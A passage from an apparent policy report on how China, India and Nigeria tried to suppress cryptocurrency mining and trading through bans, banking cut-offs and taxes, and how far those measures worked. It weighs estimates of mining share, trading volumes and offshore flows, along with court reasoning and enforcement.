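The ban reduced bitcoin mining in China but fell well short of eliminating it. On a crude estimate, it removed a third of the mining that China would otherwise have had in January 2022, on top of everything it stopped during the summer. China's share had been falling by about 1.6 percentage points a month before the ban. If that trend had continued from April 2021, the share would have been about 32% in January 2022, but it was 21%. The June and January figures for China in the table are almost the same, but comparing them understates the ban's effect because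 June was already a month of closures and the world total grew by more than half in the meantime.

Later estimates come from other sources and are not strictly comparable. Hashrate Index, a data service for the mining industry, put China's share at about 14% in October 2025, third in the world. The network had grown so much that this share was about 145 exahashes per second, more than the entire world had in June 2021. Newer machines compute far more hashes with the same electricity, so Chinese miners' electricity use rose much less than their hash rate.

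### What happened to trading

Trading has no equivalent of mining difficulty, a number that nobody can disguise. The main recent estimates come from Chainalysis' *East Asia Crypto Adoption Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. According to Lee (2026), *Korea's $449 bil. crypto economy leads in East Asia*, the report puts China's cryptocurrency economy at $176.3 billion, of which 59.1% moved peer-to-peer. The International Business Times article on the same research gives $104.1 billion for stablecoin transfers by people in China who hold their own keys. This is 59% of $176.3 billion, so it almost certainly describes the same money as the peer-to-peer share.

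The number of Chinese wallets sending stablecoins in this way was 43 times higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. They made 18.1 million transfers over the year, averaging about $5,750 each, which is more than most people spend on shopping but less than a large company would move. Together, the wallets held about $3.1 billion on average, so the average dollar changed hands about 34 times in the year, or once every 11 days. People using stablecoins mainly for saving would hold them for longer.

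The ban did not prevent the growth in private wallets, which is a real failure, but it did not cause that growth either. According to the International Business Times headline, the ban "pushed" the money outside regulated firms, which used to check who was paying whom, but the timing doesn't fit. If the ban had driven people from exchanges into private wallets, the number of wallets should have jumped in late 2021 and 2022. Instead, it was still less than a fortieth of its present level more than two years after the ban. Something later must explain most of the growth, perhaps the wider use of stablecoins in trade or worries about Chinese property and savings.

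Better detection may also explain part of the growth. Chainalysis's figure for Chinese stablecoin flows in 2024 was less than a fifth of Reuter's. If Chainalysis now recognizes more Chinese wallets, its totals would rise even if trading did not. One person can also open many wallets, so the number of users may have grown by less than the 43-fold increase in wallets.

The opposite reading is that the ban worked well enough, and comparison with the neighbours favours it. The totals that Lee reports look quite similar until one divides them by population:

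| Economy | Cryptocurrency economy, year to June 2026 | Per person (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $449.1 billion | $8,700 |
| Japan | $228.3 billion | $1,900 |
| Hong Kong | $192.2 billion | $26,000 |
| China (mainland) | $176.3 billion | $125 |
| Taiwan | $140.4 billion | $6,000 |

The average South Korean moves about 70 times as much cryptocurrency as the average person in mainland China, though average incomes in South Korea are less than three times as high. If Chainalysis still misses as much Chinese activity as it seems to have missed in 2024, the true Chinese figure is five and a half times higher, or just under $700 per person. That is still far below the figure for Japan, which has never been the most enthusiastic market in the region. People in mainland China were eager buyers before 2017, so there is no obvious reason why they would trade so little if trading were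 legal.

None of these neighbours is a perfect guide to how much people in China would trade without the bans. South Koreans trade unusually heavily, and Hong Kong, a Chinese city with its own financial laws, is an international financial centre whose total may well include mainland money. Licensed firms there took in a net $17.4 billion by mid-2026. But the gap between China and these neighbours is so wide that the bans very probably suppressed a large part of China's trading.

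It is harder to say which ban caused the decline. Forkast's *East Asia falls from 1st to 4th place* reports a Chainalysis estimate that the region's share of worldwide transactions fell from 31% in April 2019 to 14% in June 2021. That fall came before the September 2021 notice, and some of it only reflects faster growth in other regions. The closure of the exchanges in 2017 had already removed the easiest way to buy bitcoin. By 2021 most casual users had probably left, and those who remained when the second ban came had already found a way around the first.

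The cryptocurrency use that remains in China is smaller and different in kind. Exporters can still take payment in stablecoins, and families can still get savings out of the country, but no shop advertises that it takes bitcoin and no company in China can openly run an exchange. The bans achieve most of what a government wants if it is worried about speculation by the general public. They achieve much less if it is worried about capital leaving the country, because the people with the most money to move have the best reason to learn how.

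Criminals also have good reasons to learn how to get around the ban. Chinese-language money-laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025, about a fifth of the cryptocurrency laundered worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). They had grown from a handful of wallets to nearly 1,800 in a few years. Many of these groups may be outside China, so the ban can't be the only cause of this growth.

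### Why mining returned

The central government never announced that it had relaxed the mining ban, and it still issues notices telling local officials to find and close mines. Mining could have recovered even if enforcement stayed the same, because bitcoin's price rose several times over between late 2022 and 2025. Deterring people takes a larger penalty when breaking a ban is more profitable, so a fine that closed a mine in 2022 might have been a tolerable business expense three years later.

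Officials also appear to have looked less hard for mines. The 2021 crackdown came in a year of serious power shortages, when factories in many provinces had to close for days at a time. Mines competed with them for electricity, and the planning agency could fairly say that mining used a lot of energy and contributed little to the economy. China has since built wind and solar farms at a record pace, many of them in the far west, where there are too few power lines to carry all the electricity to the cities on the coast. Reuters reported in November 2025 that miners were back in Xinjiang, and one of them explained that people mined there because much of the region's energy could not be sent elsewhere. Sales by Canaan, a maker of mining machines, also suggest that miners have returned to China. The country accounted for 2.8% of its revenue in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Machine sales are useful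 evidence because, unlike internet addresses, they don't depend on where a miner appears to be.

Where there is surplus power, almost everyone near a bitcoin mine gains from leaving it alone. The power station sells electricity that would otherwise go to waste, and a data centre with empty halls gets a tenant. The harms that concern Beijing, such as capital flight or missed energy targets, fall on the country as a whole. Beijing tried to give local governments a reason to act by making the ban part of their assessments, but this relied on local officials to report mines they might prefer to overlook.

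Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, gave a mining company subsidies and a guaranteed power supply from 2017. The company came to use about a tenth of the city's electricity, and Xiao had officials falsify statistics to conceal this. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for taking bribes and for abuse of power over the mine. Despite China's tight political control, the official who should have closed the mine had protected it for years.

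Hardly anyone needed the mines, though. When they closed in 2021, some dam owners and local treasuries lost income and the miners lost their business, but no hospital or factory stopped working. Miners resisted by hiding or moving rather than by lobbying or protesting. China's ban is therefore a good test of whether a state can find and close large computing sites against their owners' wishes. It is weaker evidence about sites that the rest of the economy relies on, such as many AI data centres.

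### Rules and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

On 28 November 2025 the People's Bank of China met with twelve other authorities, including the police and the highest court. Its statement, *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*, claims "notable results" since 2021 but admits that speculation has "resurged recently" and brought crime with it. The officials kept the ban and singled out stablecoins for the first time at this level, because their users are hard to identify.

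On 6 February 2026, the central bank and seven other authorities replaced the 2021 trading notice with Notice No. 42. Much of the wording is the same, according to *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42* (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. Cryptocurrency businesses remain illegal, contracts void and new mines prohibited. The main changes concern what Chinese people and companies do abroad.

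Under the old notice, a Chinese team could set up a company in Singapore or the Cayman Islands and issue a token there. The new notice forbids any foreign entity controlled by someone in China from doing this without approval. Liao and colleagues expect regulators to read "control" broadly, so that it covers contracts and technical dominance as well as shares. They discuss how the rule might apply even to a decentralized autonomous organization, a group that makes decisions by letting token holders vote. Regulators could look for whoever controls the organization in practice by tracing who received the first tokens and who proposes the important votes, and treat that person as the issuer.

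The notice separately bars anyone, Chinese or foreign, from issuing a stablecoin tied to the yuan abroad without approval, China Daily reported. China can do little to a foreign issuer with no business or staff in the country, but most companies large enough to matter would hesitate to break the rule.

The authorities treated tokenized assets somewhat more leniently. These are blockchain tokens that represent a claim on something like a building or a loan. Fangda Partners, another Chinese law firm, points out that China has specifically allowed them for the first time. But Liao and colleagues explain that the business is still forbidden inside mainland China, and companies can only apply to issue the tokens abroad, backed by domestic assets.

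Police have kept working alongside the rules. *How do Chinese police seize cryptocurrency?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a rare technical paper on how investigators break into devices, trace funds and freeze them. In September 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, warned the public that cryptocurrency's anonymity is an illusion, according to *Virtual currencies not a legal ‘safe haven’ for criminal activities* (Global Times, 2026). The warning is partly meant to frighten people, but it has some basis, because the ledger is public and permanent and the police need to link a wallet to a name only once. They can do this for a suspect they already have, but 18 million transfers a year are too many for them to do it for everyone.

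The newest measure targets only one use of cryptocurrency. A State Council rule on cross-border gambling, in force from 1 January 2027, also covers cryptocurrency transfers and financing linked to gambling. EconoTimes' *China’s Cross-Border Gambling Rule Covers Crypto Transfers, Financing* quotes an analyst who cautions against reading the rule as an order to the big exchanges.

The authorities may be treating ordinary trade payments more leniently. The 2021 notice prohibited foreign firms from serving mainland residents, whereas the new one prohibits them from doing so "illegally", which could mean that some services are legal. Liao and colleagues think that foreign payment companies might be able to use stablecoins to settle cross-border payments. They note that businesses want such services and that enforcement does not seem to focus on them. Their view is preliminary, and they are lawyers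 whose clients would like it to be true. If they are right, the authorities are starting to allow the one use of cryptocurrency that part of the Chinese economy has come to find useful.

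## India's banking ban, its defeat in court and the tax that followed

China eventually outlawed all cryptocurrency business. India never went that far, although its government had cancelled most of the country's banknotes by value overnight in 2016. In 2018 its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, barred banks from serving cryptocurrency businesses. The Supreme Court overturned the ban two years later, and in 2022 the government imposed a heavy tax on cryptocurrency instead.

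### The circular of April 2018

The Reserve Bank of India had already warned the public about cryptocurrency three times by April 2018. Its circular *Prohibition on dealing in Virtual Currencies (VCs)* (2018), dated 6 April, immediately barred banks, non-bank lenders and payment companies from trading cryptocurrency or helping anyone else to trade it. They could not provide accounts to exchanges, lend against tokens or transfer money connected with a purchase or sale. Companies that already had such customers had three months to drop them.

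The circular applied only to companies that the central bank regulates, which did not include the exchanges or their customers. Indians could still own bitcoin, swap it for other tokens, and spend it with anyone who accepted it, including a few restaurants. Nigeria's central bank issued a similar order in 2021.

An exchange collects rupees from buyers, pays sellers and keeps a commission, so it can hardly operate without a bank. Three exchanges together had about 1.7 million verified users, held 13.65 billion rupees (about $200 million) of those users' money, and handled roughly 50 billion rupees ($750 million) of trades a month. The industry supplied these figures, which Justice Ramasubramanian (2020) recorded in *Internet and Mobile Association of India Versus Reserve Bank of India*, the Supreme Court's judgment on the circular.

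### What happened to trading

Trading rose at first. A May 2018 Reuters report in Business Standard describes investors rushing to turn rupees into tokens while banks would still transfer the money. Once they had tokens, they could keep swapping them without a bank.

Exchanges then began to close. Koinex, one of the largest, shut down on 27 June 2019, after Zebpay, Coinome and Coindelta, according to The Block's *Another top Indian crypto exchange, Koinex, is shutting down amidst regulatory uncertainty*. Its co-founder blamed the closure of the bank accounts that held customers' deposits. At least one bank went further than the circular required. When the exchange company Discidium asked to close its account in May 2018, the bank kept the 120 million rupees in it, although the central bank had never told it to freeze the account. Discidium got its money back only when the Supreme Court ordered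 it.

Koinex traded $265 million at its peak in December 2017, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Citing Regulatory Duress, Another Indian Crypto Platform, Koinex, Shuts Down*. Shome (2019), in *Indian Crypto Exchange Koinex Shuts Services, Blames Regulations*, reports $4.4 million in May 2019, a fall of at least 98%. The circular can't have caused the whole fall, because December 2017 was the height of a worldwide boom and bitcoin cost about half as much by May 2019. Some of Koinex's customers had probably moved to rivals.

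One rival, WazirX, had opened a month before the circular. It launched a peer-to-peer service three days after the banks' deadline, according to FactorDaily's *One of India's oldest cryptocurrency exchanges is shutting down*. WazirX held the seller's tokens until the buyer had paid the seller by bank transfer, so no rupees passed through the exchange. Jain, in *How investors are coming into cryptocurrency market despite RBI's ban*, asked whether people could flout a ban without explicitly breaking the rules. The banks handling these transfers were arguably breaking the rules, since the circular covered any transfer relating to a purchase of cryptocurrency, but they had no easy way to know they were doing so.

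P2P trading seems to have replaced only a small part of the volume the exchanges lost, at least at first. FactorDaily reports that Indian bitcoin trades on Paxful, a foreign P2P site, peaked at 5 million rupees a week in 2018. The three exchanges in the court case had handled more than 2,000 times as much. This comparison leaves out WazirX, and it exaggerates the loss because Paxful was one of several such sites and exchange customers often trade the same money back and forth.

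The exchanges told the court that the circular amounted to a total prohibition, but also that it had failed to curb trading. Ramasubramanian replied that the two claims couldn't both be right. Both could be close to the truth if the first is about exchanges and the second about traders, since the circular nearly removed the exchanges from India but left determined traders several ways to continue.

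### Why the Supreme Court struck the circular down

The Internet and Mobile Association of India, an industry body, brought one of the two cases. Several exchange companies brought the other, together with their founders and shareholders and a few individual traders. Including the founders helped because only citizens can claim the constitutional right to carry on a business, and an association of companies is not a citizen.

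The exchanges first argued that cryptocurrency is a commodity and therefore outside the central bank's authority. The court disagreed because people can use cryptocurrency as money whatever the law calls it, and the central bank is responsible for the country's currency and payments. Ramasubramanian wrote that the bank may regulate or prohibit anything that could threaten the financial system, and that its power is "not merely curative but also preventive". He also found it ironic that the exchanges wanted a central bank to let them use bank accounts, since cryptocurrency was invented to do away with central banks.

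The exchanges won on proportionality, the principle that the state may restrict a right only as far as its purpose justifies. Under the court's four-part test, a measure must have a proper purpose and a rational connection to it, there must be no less invasive alternative, and the aim must be important enough to justify limiting the right. Since a business that loses its bank account usually has to close, the court put the burden on the central bank to show that the public interest called for a measure so close to a prohibition.

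Even after watching the exchanges for five years, the central bank had no evidence that they had harmed any bank it supervised. It considered milder measures only in September 2019, long after issuing the circular, when the court ordered it to answer the exchanges in detail. It rejected their proposals, which included minimum capital, insurance and stricter identity checks. The court did not examine those answers closely. It gave more weight to the central bank's insistence that it had not banned cryptocurrency. That position made it hard for the central bank to explain why lawful businesses should lose their bank accounts. On 4 March 2020 the court set the circular aside.

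### Acting before harm is visible

The court's two main conclusions are in tension. The central bank may act before any harm occurs, but to justify a measure this severe it has to show "at least some semblance of any damage suffered by its regulated entities", and if it acts early enough there will be no damage to show. The Centre for Internet and Society concludes in *Cryptocurrencies in India Get a Second Wind* that a new circular would need data on actual harm, and expects the central bank to regulate instead. In *Let's Trade Crypto*, Dewan and Naik, who worked on the exchanges' side of the case, also read the judgment as requiring authorities to have reliable data before they make policy.

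A regulator that ordered an AI system shut down because of a predicted catastrophe would have the same problem in a court that reasoned this way. Waiting for evidence is tolerable when harm builds up gradually, as losses at a few banks might have, but it is a bad rule when harm could come all at once.

Other courts might not follow this reasoning, though, and even in India a different order might have survived. The court counted only harm to banks because those are the institutions the central bank supervises. The central bank had told the court about GainBitcoin, a 20-billion-rupee fraud against Indian investors, but the court still struck down the circular. An agency responsible for protecting the public could have used the fraud to make a stronger case. A ban passed by Parliament would also have been easier to defend. The exchanges' own lawyer argued that courts should defer strongly to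 the legislature on economic policy and only weakly to a regulator, and a law against cryptocurrency would have removed the objection that the exchanges' business was legal.

The case also took so long that the circular stayed in force for almost 23 months, and Koinex had been closed for eight months when the exchanges won. A regulator that needs to stop something quickly may not mind losing in court two years later if the danger has passed or the system is hard to restart. Indian exchanges were easy to restart, and by 2022 they again had millions of customers.

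### The bills that never became law

While the case was going on, a committee of senior officials was considering whether to ask parliament for a full ban. At its November 2017 meeting, members thought a ban would be hard to enforce and might drive some operators underground. At the next meeting, the central bank's deputy governor argued for a ban. In March 2018 the tax authorities proposed banning cryptocurrency in stages, because many people had already invested in it.

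The committee's first draft bill, in 2018, would have allowed trading on recognized exchanges, with a central register of holdings and transactions. Within a year the committee reversed itself, and its 2019 bill would have prohibited mining, holding, selling or using cryptocurrency and created an official digital rupee. Entrackr reported that the government was proposing prison terms of up to ten years.

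Neither bill became law. Ramasubramanian remarked that the government had been unable to decide, despite several committees and two drafts that took opposite positions. That indecision is probably the main reason, but politicians were probably also reluctant to imprison people for holding cryptocurrency when so many had bought it legally. The central bank did later issue a digital currency, which was the less controversial half of the 2019 bill.

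### The tax of 2022

The government next tried to suppress cryptocurrency through taxes. From 1 April 2022 it taxed gains at 30% and did not let traders deduct their losses. From 1 July buyers or exchanges also had to withhold 1% of the price on sales above 10,000 rupees (about $120) and pass it to the government. This description of the tax rules comes from the Esya Centre, a technology think tank in New Delhi that has produced most of the research on the tax.

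Someone who made 100,000 rupees on one token and lost 100,000 on another owed 30,000 in tax despite making nothing overall. The 1% was an advance payment that traders could set against their tax bill for the year, so it hardly affected a person who bought some bitcoin and sold it a year later. But the Income Tax Department applied it every time a day trader closed a position. A trader who sold their whole balance once a day would have about half of it left to trade with after 70 days, even if prices never moved. The government refunded any excess only after the trader filed a tax return. The tax was hardest on the customers exchanges most needed, because frequent traders supply most of an exchange's volume and make it easy for others to find a buyer.

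Trading fell immediately after 1 April. Forkast reported drops of 72% at WazirX, 59% at ZebPay, 52% at CoinDCX and 41% at BitBns. Industry estimates of the fall were often smaller. According to Fortune (2022), the head of a trade body put it at 30–40% for most platforms, and CoinDCX's chief executive put it at 30–35% for his own exchange and blamed it partly on a flat bitcoin price.

Forkast reported that exchanges also lost support that month from UPI, India's main instant-payment system, and from the payment company MobiKwik. The central bank had issued no new circular, so the exchanges lost much of their access to rupees without an order they could challenge in court. Because the April figures reflect both the 30% tax and the loss of payment support, they cannot be used to isolate the tax's effect.

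July is a better test because only the 1% withholding was new. Blockworks reported that volumes at the same four exchanges fell by 10% to 70% within a week. CoinDCX's daily volume fell from roughly $6 million to $2 million. Some people had presumably sold early to avoid the withholding, which would exaggerate the drop, but the decline lasted. *2026 India Crypto Offshore Trading Statistics*, published by KoinX, which sells cryptocurrency tax software, cites a study by NALSAR, an Indian law university. The study found that between February 2022 and January 2024, volume on domestic exchanges fell by about 97% and active users by about 81%. Bitcoin's price collapsed in 2022 but had largely recovered by January 2024, so the market alone can't explain the decline.

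### How much trading moved abroad

Foreign exchanges that ignored Indian law did not withhold the 1%, so Indian traders could avoid it by opening accounts there. The Esya Centre (2022) made the first attempt to measure the effect, by comparing the volumes and Indian users of domestic and foreign exchanges. According to Forkast, it estimated that $3.85 billion of trading moved abroad between February and October 2022. The study also projected that Indian exchanges could lose $1.2 trillion of trading over the next four years, but this forecast is unreliable because it implies a rate of loss almost 60 times the one the study had measured.

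A second study, *Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source* (Gautam, 2023), combined a causal analysis of how the 1% withholding had affected exchanges' reach, activity and web traffic with a survey of industry experts about P2P trading. The study estimated that 3 to 5 million people had moved to foreign platforms, according to *Up to 5 million crypto users shifted to offshore trading platforms* (Kaushal, 2023). That range is wide, and web traffic is a poor guide to how much money people move.

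Later estimates express the shift as tax that the government failed to collect. Since the rate is 1%, the trading behind each figure is 100 times as large:

| Published | Source of estimate | Tax not collected since July 2022 | Trading abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Esya Centre | 35 billion rupees | 3.5 trillion rupees |
| December 2024 | Esya Centre | over 60 billion rupees | over 6 trillion rupees |
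| November 2025 | Report backed by CoinDCX | 110 billion rupees | 11 trillion rupees |

Kaushal reports the first of these figures, ThePrint the second, and Singh (2025) the third, in *Indian Crypto Tax Rules Push 90% Trading Offshore, Costing Government Billions*. "Not collected" is also a little misleading, because much of this trading would not have happened if traders had had to pay the tax.

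Most of the people who produced these numbers want a lower tax. CoinDCX, an Indian exchange, would gain customers if the tax were cut. In its acknowledgements, the Esya Centre thanks Taxsutra, a tax-information company, for "knowledge support" with the first study and the Bharat Web3 Association, an industry group, for help with the survey in the second. The acknowledgements do not name a funder.

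KoinX's *India 1% TDS on Crypto Statistics for 2026* reproduces figures that the finance ministry gave parliament on transactions declared for the withholding tax. They came to 221 billion rupees in the first nine months, 363 billion in the year to March 2024 and 512 billion (about $6 billion) the following year. The total of 1.1 trillion rupees is a tenth of the CoinDCX-backed report's estimate of 11 trillion, which fits its claim that over 90% of Indian trading takes place abroad. But that claim depends on the offshore estimate, which no official figure confirms.

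The rise in declared trading is weak evidence that the suppression was wearing off. The increase in the last of those years was 41%, whereas worldwide trading roughly quadrupled between 2023 and late 2024, according to a report posted by Taxindiaonline (2025). And if the exchanges' figures in the court case were right, just three of them were handling trades at a rate of 600 billion rupees a year in 2018, more than the whole country declared seven years later. The two measures don't count quite the same things, but bitcoin was worth many times more by the later date, so one would expect the later figure to be far higher.

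The tax therefore suppressed trading on Indian exchanges, probably by a lot, but reduced overall trading by Indians much less. It also weakened the government's best control point, because a foreign exchange with no office in India may not report trades to the Indian authorities or obey Indian courts.

From late 2023 the government tried to close this gap by blocking foreign exchanges. The Esya Centre's *Taxes and Takedowns* treats the blocks and the tax as India's two main policy tools for cryptocurrency. The blocks keep out casual visitors, but traders can get around them with a VPN, as in China. A year later the Esya Centre still expected Indians to trade 17.7 trillion rupees abroad over the following five years, and the CoinDCX-backed estimate came almost two years after the blocks began. If the blocks had moved most traders back to Indian exchanges, declared trading should have risen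 far more than it did.

### India's position in 2026

India still has no law banning cryptocurrency or licensing it as a financial product. People may own and trade it, and they pay the 30% tax on any profit. In July 2026 the central bank told a parliamentary committee that cryptocurrency was a threat to an emerging economy and that India should not legalize it at this stage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Warns Parliament Panel on Crypto as Economic Threat* (2026). Government documents from the same month show that the central bank favours a policy that leans towards prohibition and that tax officials are worried about offshore trading and misreported gains, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Reiterates Crypto Policy Should Lean Towards Prohibition, Flags Tax Risks*.

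The finance ministry doesn't want to regulate cryptocurrency either. It told the committee it would rather promote the central bank's digital currency, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre opposes cryptocurrency regulation over investor risks* (2026). In October the central bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, repeated his concerns about monetary sovereignty and capital flows but supported the underlying ledger technology, according to Rediff's *RBI Governor Highlights Cautious Crypto Stance And Global Economic Pressures* (2026).

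Meanwhile, the number of users has grown several times over. The exchanges told the Supreme Court that India had about 2 million cryptocurrency investors in 2018, while the central bank estimated 5 million. Zawya's *India central bank backs crypto ban, tax department warns of evasion risks* gives 39 million in 2026, with holdings of $2 billion. That is about $50 each, though the total may well miss holdings on foreign exchanges. TRM Labs' estimate of $46 billion of retail activity in the first quarter of 2026 suggests that a much smaller group trades heavily.

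If these figures are roughly right, most Indian holders would lose little from a ban, and few seem to depend on cryptocurrency. But a ban on holding it would now make 39 million people offenders, about eight times the number of holders the central bank counted in 2018.

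## Nigeria's banking ban and its reversal

The Central Bank of Nigeria cut cryptocurrency off from the banking system in February 2021 and restored access in December 2023. More people in Nigeria than in India used cryptocurrency because they could not get dollars any other way, so Nigeria is a better test than China or India of what happens when a state bans something that part of the population needs.

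### Why Nigerians wanted cryptocurrency

Nigeria's main export is oil, and when the oil price fell in 2020 the country ran short of dollars. From July that year, banks limited how much customers could spend abroad with their cards. *Nigeria's crypto crackdown causes confusion* (Muvunyi, 2021) quotes Enogieru Osasenaga, who bought electronic gadgets online. His naira card had a limit of $100, so he could no longer pay for his purchases after the ban.

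For savers, the problem was the falling value of their money. The naira lost 60% of its value against the dollar between October 2014 and June 2022, and inflation was 16.5% in April 2022 (Smith, 2022, for S&P Global). At that inflation rate, cash loses about a seventh of its purchasing power in a year. Dollar stablecoins avoid most of that loss, and anyone with a phone can hold them.

Families also receive money from relatives abroad. Sending $200 to sub-Saharan Africa through the usual companies costs about 9%, against a world average of 6%, according to the IMF's *Stablecoins in Nigeria* (2026). It is less clear how many families used cryptocurrency instead. A manager at Paxful, a P2P platform, told Smith that remittances through it had risen a lot. Jimi Ogbobine, a consultant in Lagos, thought the ban had discouraged people, because nobody could walk into a bank and change bitcoin into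 naira. He more often saw Nigerians use cryptocurrency to get money out of the country.

Some people needed a way to pay that the government could not block. New Lines Magazine's *The Rise and Fall of Cryptocurrency in Nigeria* reports that during the 2020 protests against police brutality, the central bank suspended the bank accounts of people linked to the protests. The protesters collected donations in cryptocurrency instead, which the article says irritated the government.

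Surveys suggest that use was widespread. The exchange KuCoin reported in 2022 that 35% of Nigerians aged 18 to 60 invested in cryptocurrency or traded it, though it has an interest in reporting a high number. The IMF, in its 2026 review of Nigeria's economy, repeats a press estimate of 25.9 million users, or about 12% of the population. Neither number measures dependence, because a student with $10 of bitcoin counts the same as an importer who pays every supplier in USDT.

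People depended mostly on the dollar, and cryptocurrency was a way to get it. Nigeria's first regulated naira stablecoin, cNGN, uses the same kind of technology as USDT, but in early 2025, soon after its launch, about 20 wallets held it and its total supply was worth roughly $44,000. The central bank's own digital currency, the eNaira, also failed to spread beyond its first users. If dollars had been easy to get from a bank, many Nigerians would have had much less reason to use stablecoins.

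### The order of 5 February 2021

The order is only a few sentences long. In the Central Bank of Nigeria's *Letter to All Deposit Money Banks, Non-Financial Financial Institutions* (2021), two directors reminded banks that they could not deal in cryptocurrency or handle payments for exchanges. Banks had to identify customers who traded on exchanges or ran them and close their accounts immediately, whereas India's central bank had given its banks three months.

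After an outcry, the central bank issued a press release two days later arguing that nothing in the letter was new, as Baker McKenzie reported. This was only partly true. *Updated*, a legal overview from a Lagos firm (Osazuwa, Akinmodun and colleagues, 2024), describes a January 2017 circular in which the central bank told banks to stay out of cryptocurrency themselves, but also to run money-laundering checks on any customers that were exchanges. Those checks would have been pointless if banks already had to turn exchanges away.

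Like India's circular, the letter applied only to institutions that the central bank regulates, and owning cryptocurrency remained legal. Godwin Emefiele, then the central bank's governor, defended the order in the Senate. According to Semafor, he said "we know enough at this stage" to decide that cryptocurrency threatened the financial system. India's Supreme Court had wanted evidence of actual damage before accepting such an argument. Nigeria's order lasted almost three years, until the central bank itself withdrew it.

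The central bank fined several banks a combined 814 million naira for failing to freeze accounts used for cryptocurrency. Condia's *Nigeria slowly walks back two-year-old ban on crypto* puts this at about $900,000. The fines were small for a large bank, but banks had little to gain by disobeying. Access Bank, the country's largest lender, told Smith that the ban had not affected its revenues. Banks are a good control point partly because cryptocurrency customers are a small part of their business, so banks give them up easily.

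### How a P2P trade gets past the bank

Suppose a buyer wants 100 USDT, and a freelancer whose foreign client pays him in USDT wants naira. The freelancer posts an offer on a P2P platform and the buyer accepts it. The platform locks his 100 USDT so that he cannot take the buyer's money and keep the tokens. The buyer then sends 50,000 naira from her bank account to his by ordinary transfer. Once he confirms that the money has arrived, the platform releases the tokens to her. If they disagree about whether she paid, the platform reviews the evidence and decides.

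As with WazirX in India, the platform never holds the buyer's money, so it doesn't need a local bank account. As far as the bank can tell, her 50,000 naira might be rent or payment for a used phone.

P2P trading also just moves naira from one bank account to another, so it does not drain deposits from the banks as a group. Banks therefore have little commercial reason to look for these trades. This fits the IMF's finding that few deposits left Nigerian banks.

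People who trade cryptocurrency for a living are easier to find because an account that receives money from hundreds of strangers a week stands out, although a busy market stall's account may look similar. In August 2021 the central bank froze the accounts of some cryptocurrency users, alleging that they got their funds from illegal currency dealers, according to a Reuters report on TechCentral.

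Other users found each other on WhatsApp or Telegram, where no platform holds the tokens and a buyer has to trust the seller. Fraud was common at first even on platforms that held the tokens. Some exchanges then began to check traders' identities and ask for proof of funds, though no law required it.

### What the ban stopped

The ban hurt Nigerian companies most. In 2021 the country had 42 local or Africa-focused cryptocurrency start-ups, and 26 of them later closed, were sold or changed their business, according to TechCabal's *How crypto startups survived the ban in Nigeria* (2025). The ban was not the only cause. One start-up, Bitfxt, had already shut down for months after failing to raise money in 2020, and several others failed in 2023 or 2024, after cryptocurrency prices fell and the large exchange FTX collapsed.

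Some customers also found their bank accounts frozen, and others could not reach their cryptocurrency for months. Luno, a British company, eventually let Nigerians buy with vouchers from another website, but they could not convert their cryptocurrency back into naira on Luno while the ban lasted. Busha, a Nigerian exchange, had to rebuild its user base from scratch, which a founder called a "very gradual, painful process" in TechCabal's *I saw the crypto ban on social media, like everybody else*.

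Companies that also operated outside Nigeria did better. Yellow Card, which was already in seven other African countries, kept all its staff while rivals fired theirs. Even so, one of its executives called the ban "a major hindrance" in TechCabal's *The crypto ban that made us stronger* (2026). Other survivors kept customers' deposits in banks abroad or held stablecoins with foreign payment companies. The ban therefore did the most harm to the firms that Nigeria could most easily supervise, and left more of the market to foreign exchanges such as Binance.

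### How much trading the ban suppressed

Many reports from the time, such as CoinDesk's *Thriving Under Pressure* (2021), describe a boom. Nigerians received $2.4 billion of cryptocurrency in May 2021, up from $684 million in December 2020, according to Chainalysis figures quoted by CoinDesk. But bitcoin's average price slightly more than doubled between those two months, so the dollar value would have risen to roughly $1.5 billion even if Nigerians had received the same number of coins. The rest of the increase came while people in most countries were trading more cryptocurrency.

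Other figures from the same firm look much weaker. Reuters reported that Nigerians sent $132 million of cryptocurrency in March 2021, 17% more than in February, and that transactions in June were 25% higher than in June 2020. If the June figure refers to dollar value, Nigerians were moving far fewer coins than a year earlier, because bitcoin's price had more than tripled. The two series probably measure different things, since a country is unlikely to send $132 million in one month and receive $2.4 billion two months later.

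Paxful's trading volume in Nigeria rose by 57% in the year to June 2021. This says little about the total, because P2P platforms gain customers when exchanges lose their bank accounts. A comparison with countries that had no such ban is more useful. CoinDesk's *Nigeria Is the Lion of Africa in Bitcoin P2P Trading* (2021) puts Nigerian P2P trading in bitcoin at $204 million for the first half of 2021, the most in Africa, and the same column gives totals for Kenya and Ghana. Central banks there had warned people about cryptocurrency but had not ordered a mass closure of accounts. Nigeria has far more people, however, and its lead disappears when one divides by population:

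| Country | P2P bitcoin trading, first half of 2021 | Per person (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | $204 million | $0.95 |
| Kenya | $84 million | $1.60 |
| Ghana | $60 million | $1.80 |

This covers only one kind of trading, and Nigerians may also have been less active than Kenyans and Ghanaians before the ban. Comparing growth rates avoids the second problem. Chainalysis estimates that Nigeria received $56.7 billion in the year to June 2023, 9% more than the year before. Mariblock reports Chainalysis totals for sub-Saharan Africa of $100.6 billion and $117.1 billion for the same two years. Without Nigeria, the region's total rose 24%, from $48.6 billion to $60.4 billion.

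The ban may have caused part of that gap, but Nigeria also had a severe shortage of banknotes in early 2023, which disrupted trade of all kinds. If private deals, which Chainalysis misses, were a growing share of Nigerian cryptocurrency trading, the true growth was higher than 9%.

The IMF's review concludes that the 2021 order moved activity into less regulated channels "rather than reducing the overall scale of flows". There is good evidence that activity moved, but the slower growth suggests that people would have traded somewhat more without the ban. Any reduction was clearly much smaller than in China. Nigerians received about $250 of cryptocurrency per person in the year to June 2023, twice the latest figure for mainland China, though their incomes are much lower. This fits Hendrickson and Luther's model, in which a ban is harder to enforce where people distrust the official currency.

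### Why the central bank reversed the ban

On 22 December 2023 the central bank let banks serve cryptocurrency businesses again. It said that global trends had shown a need to regulate these businesses.

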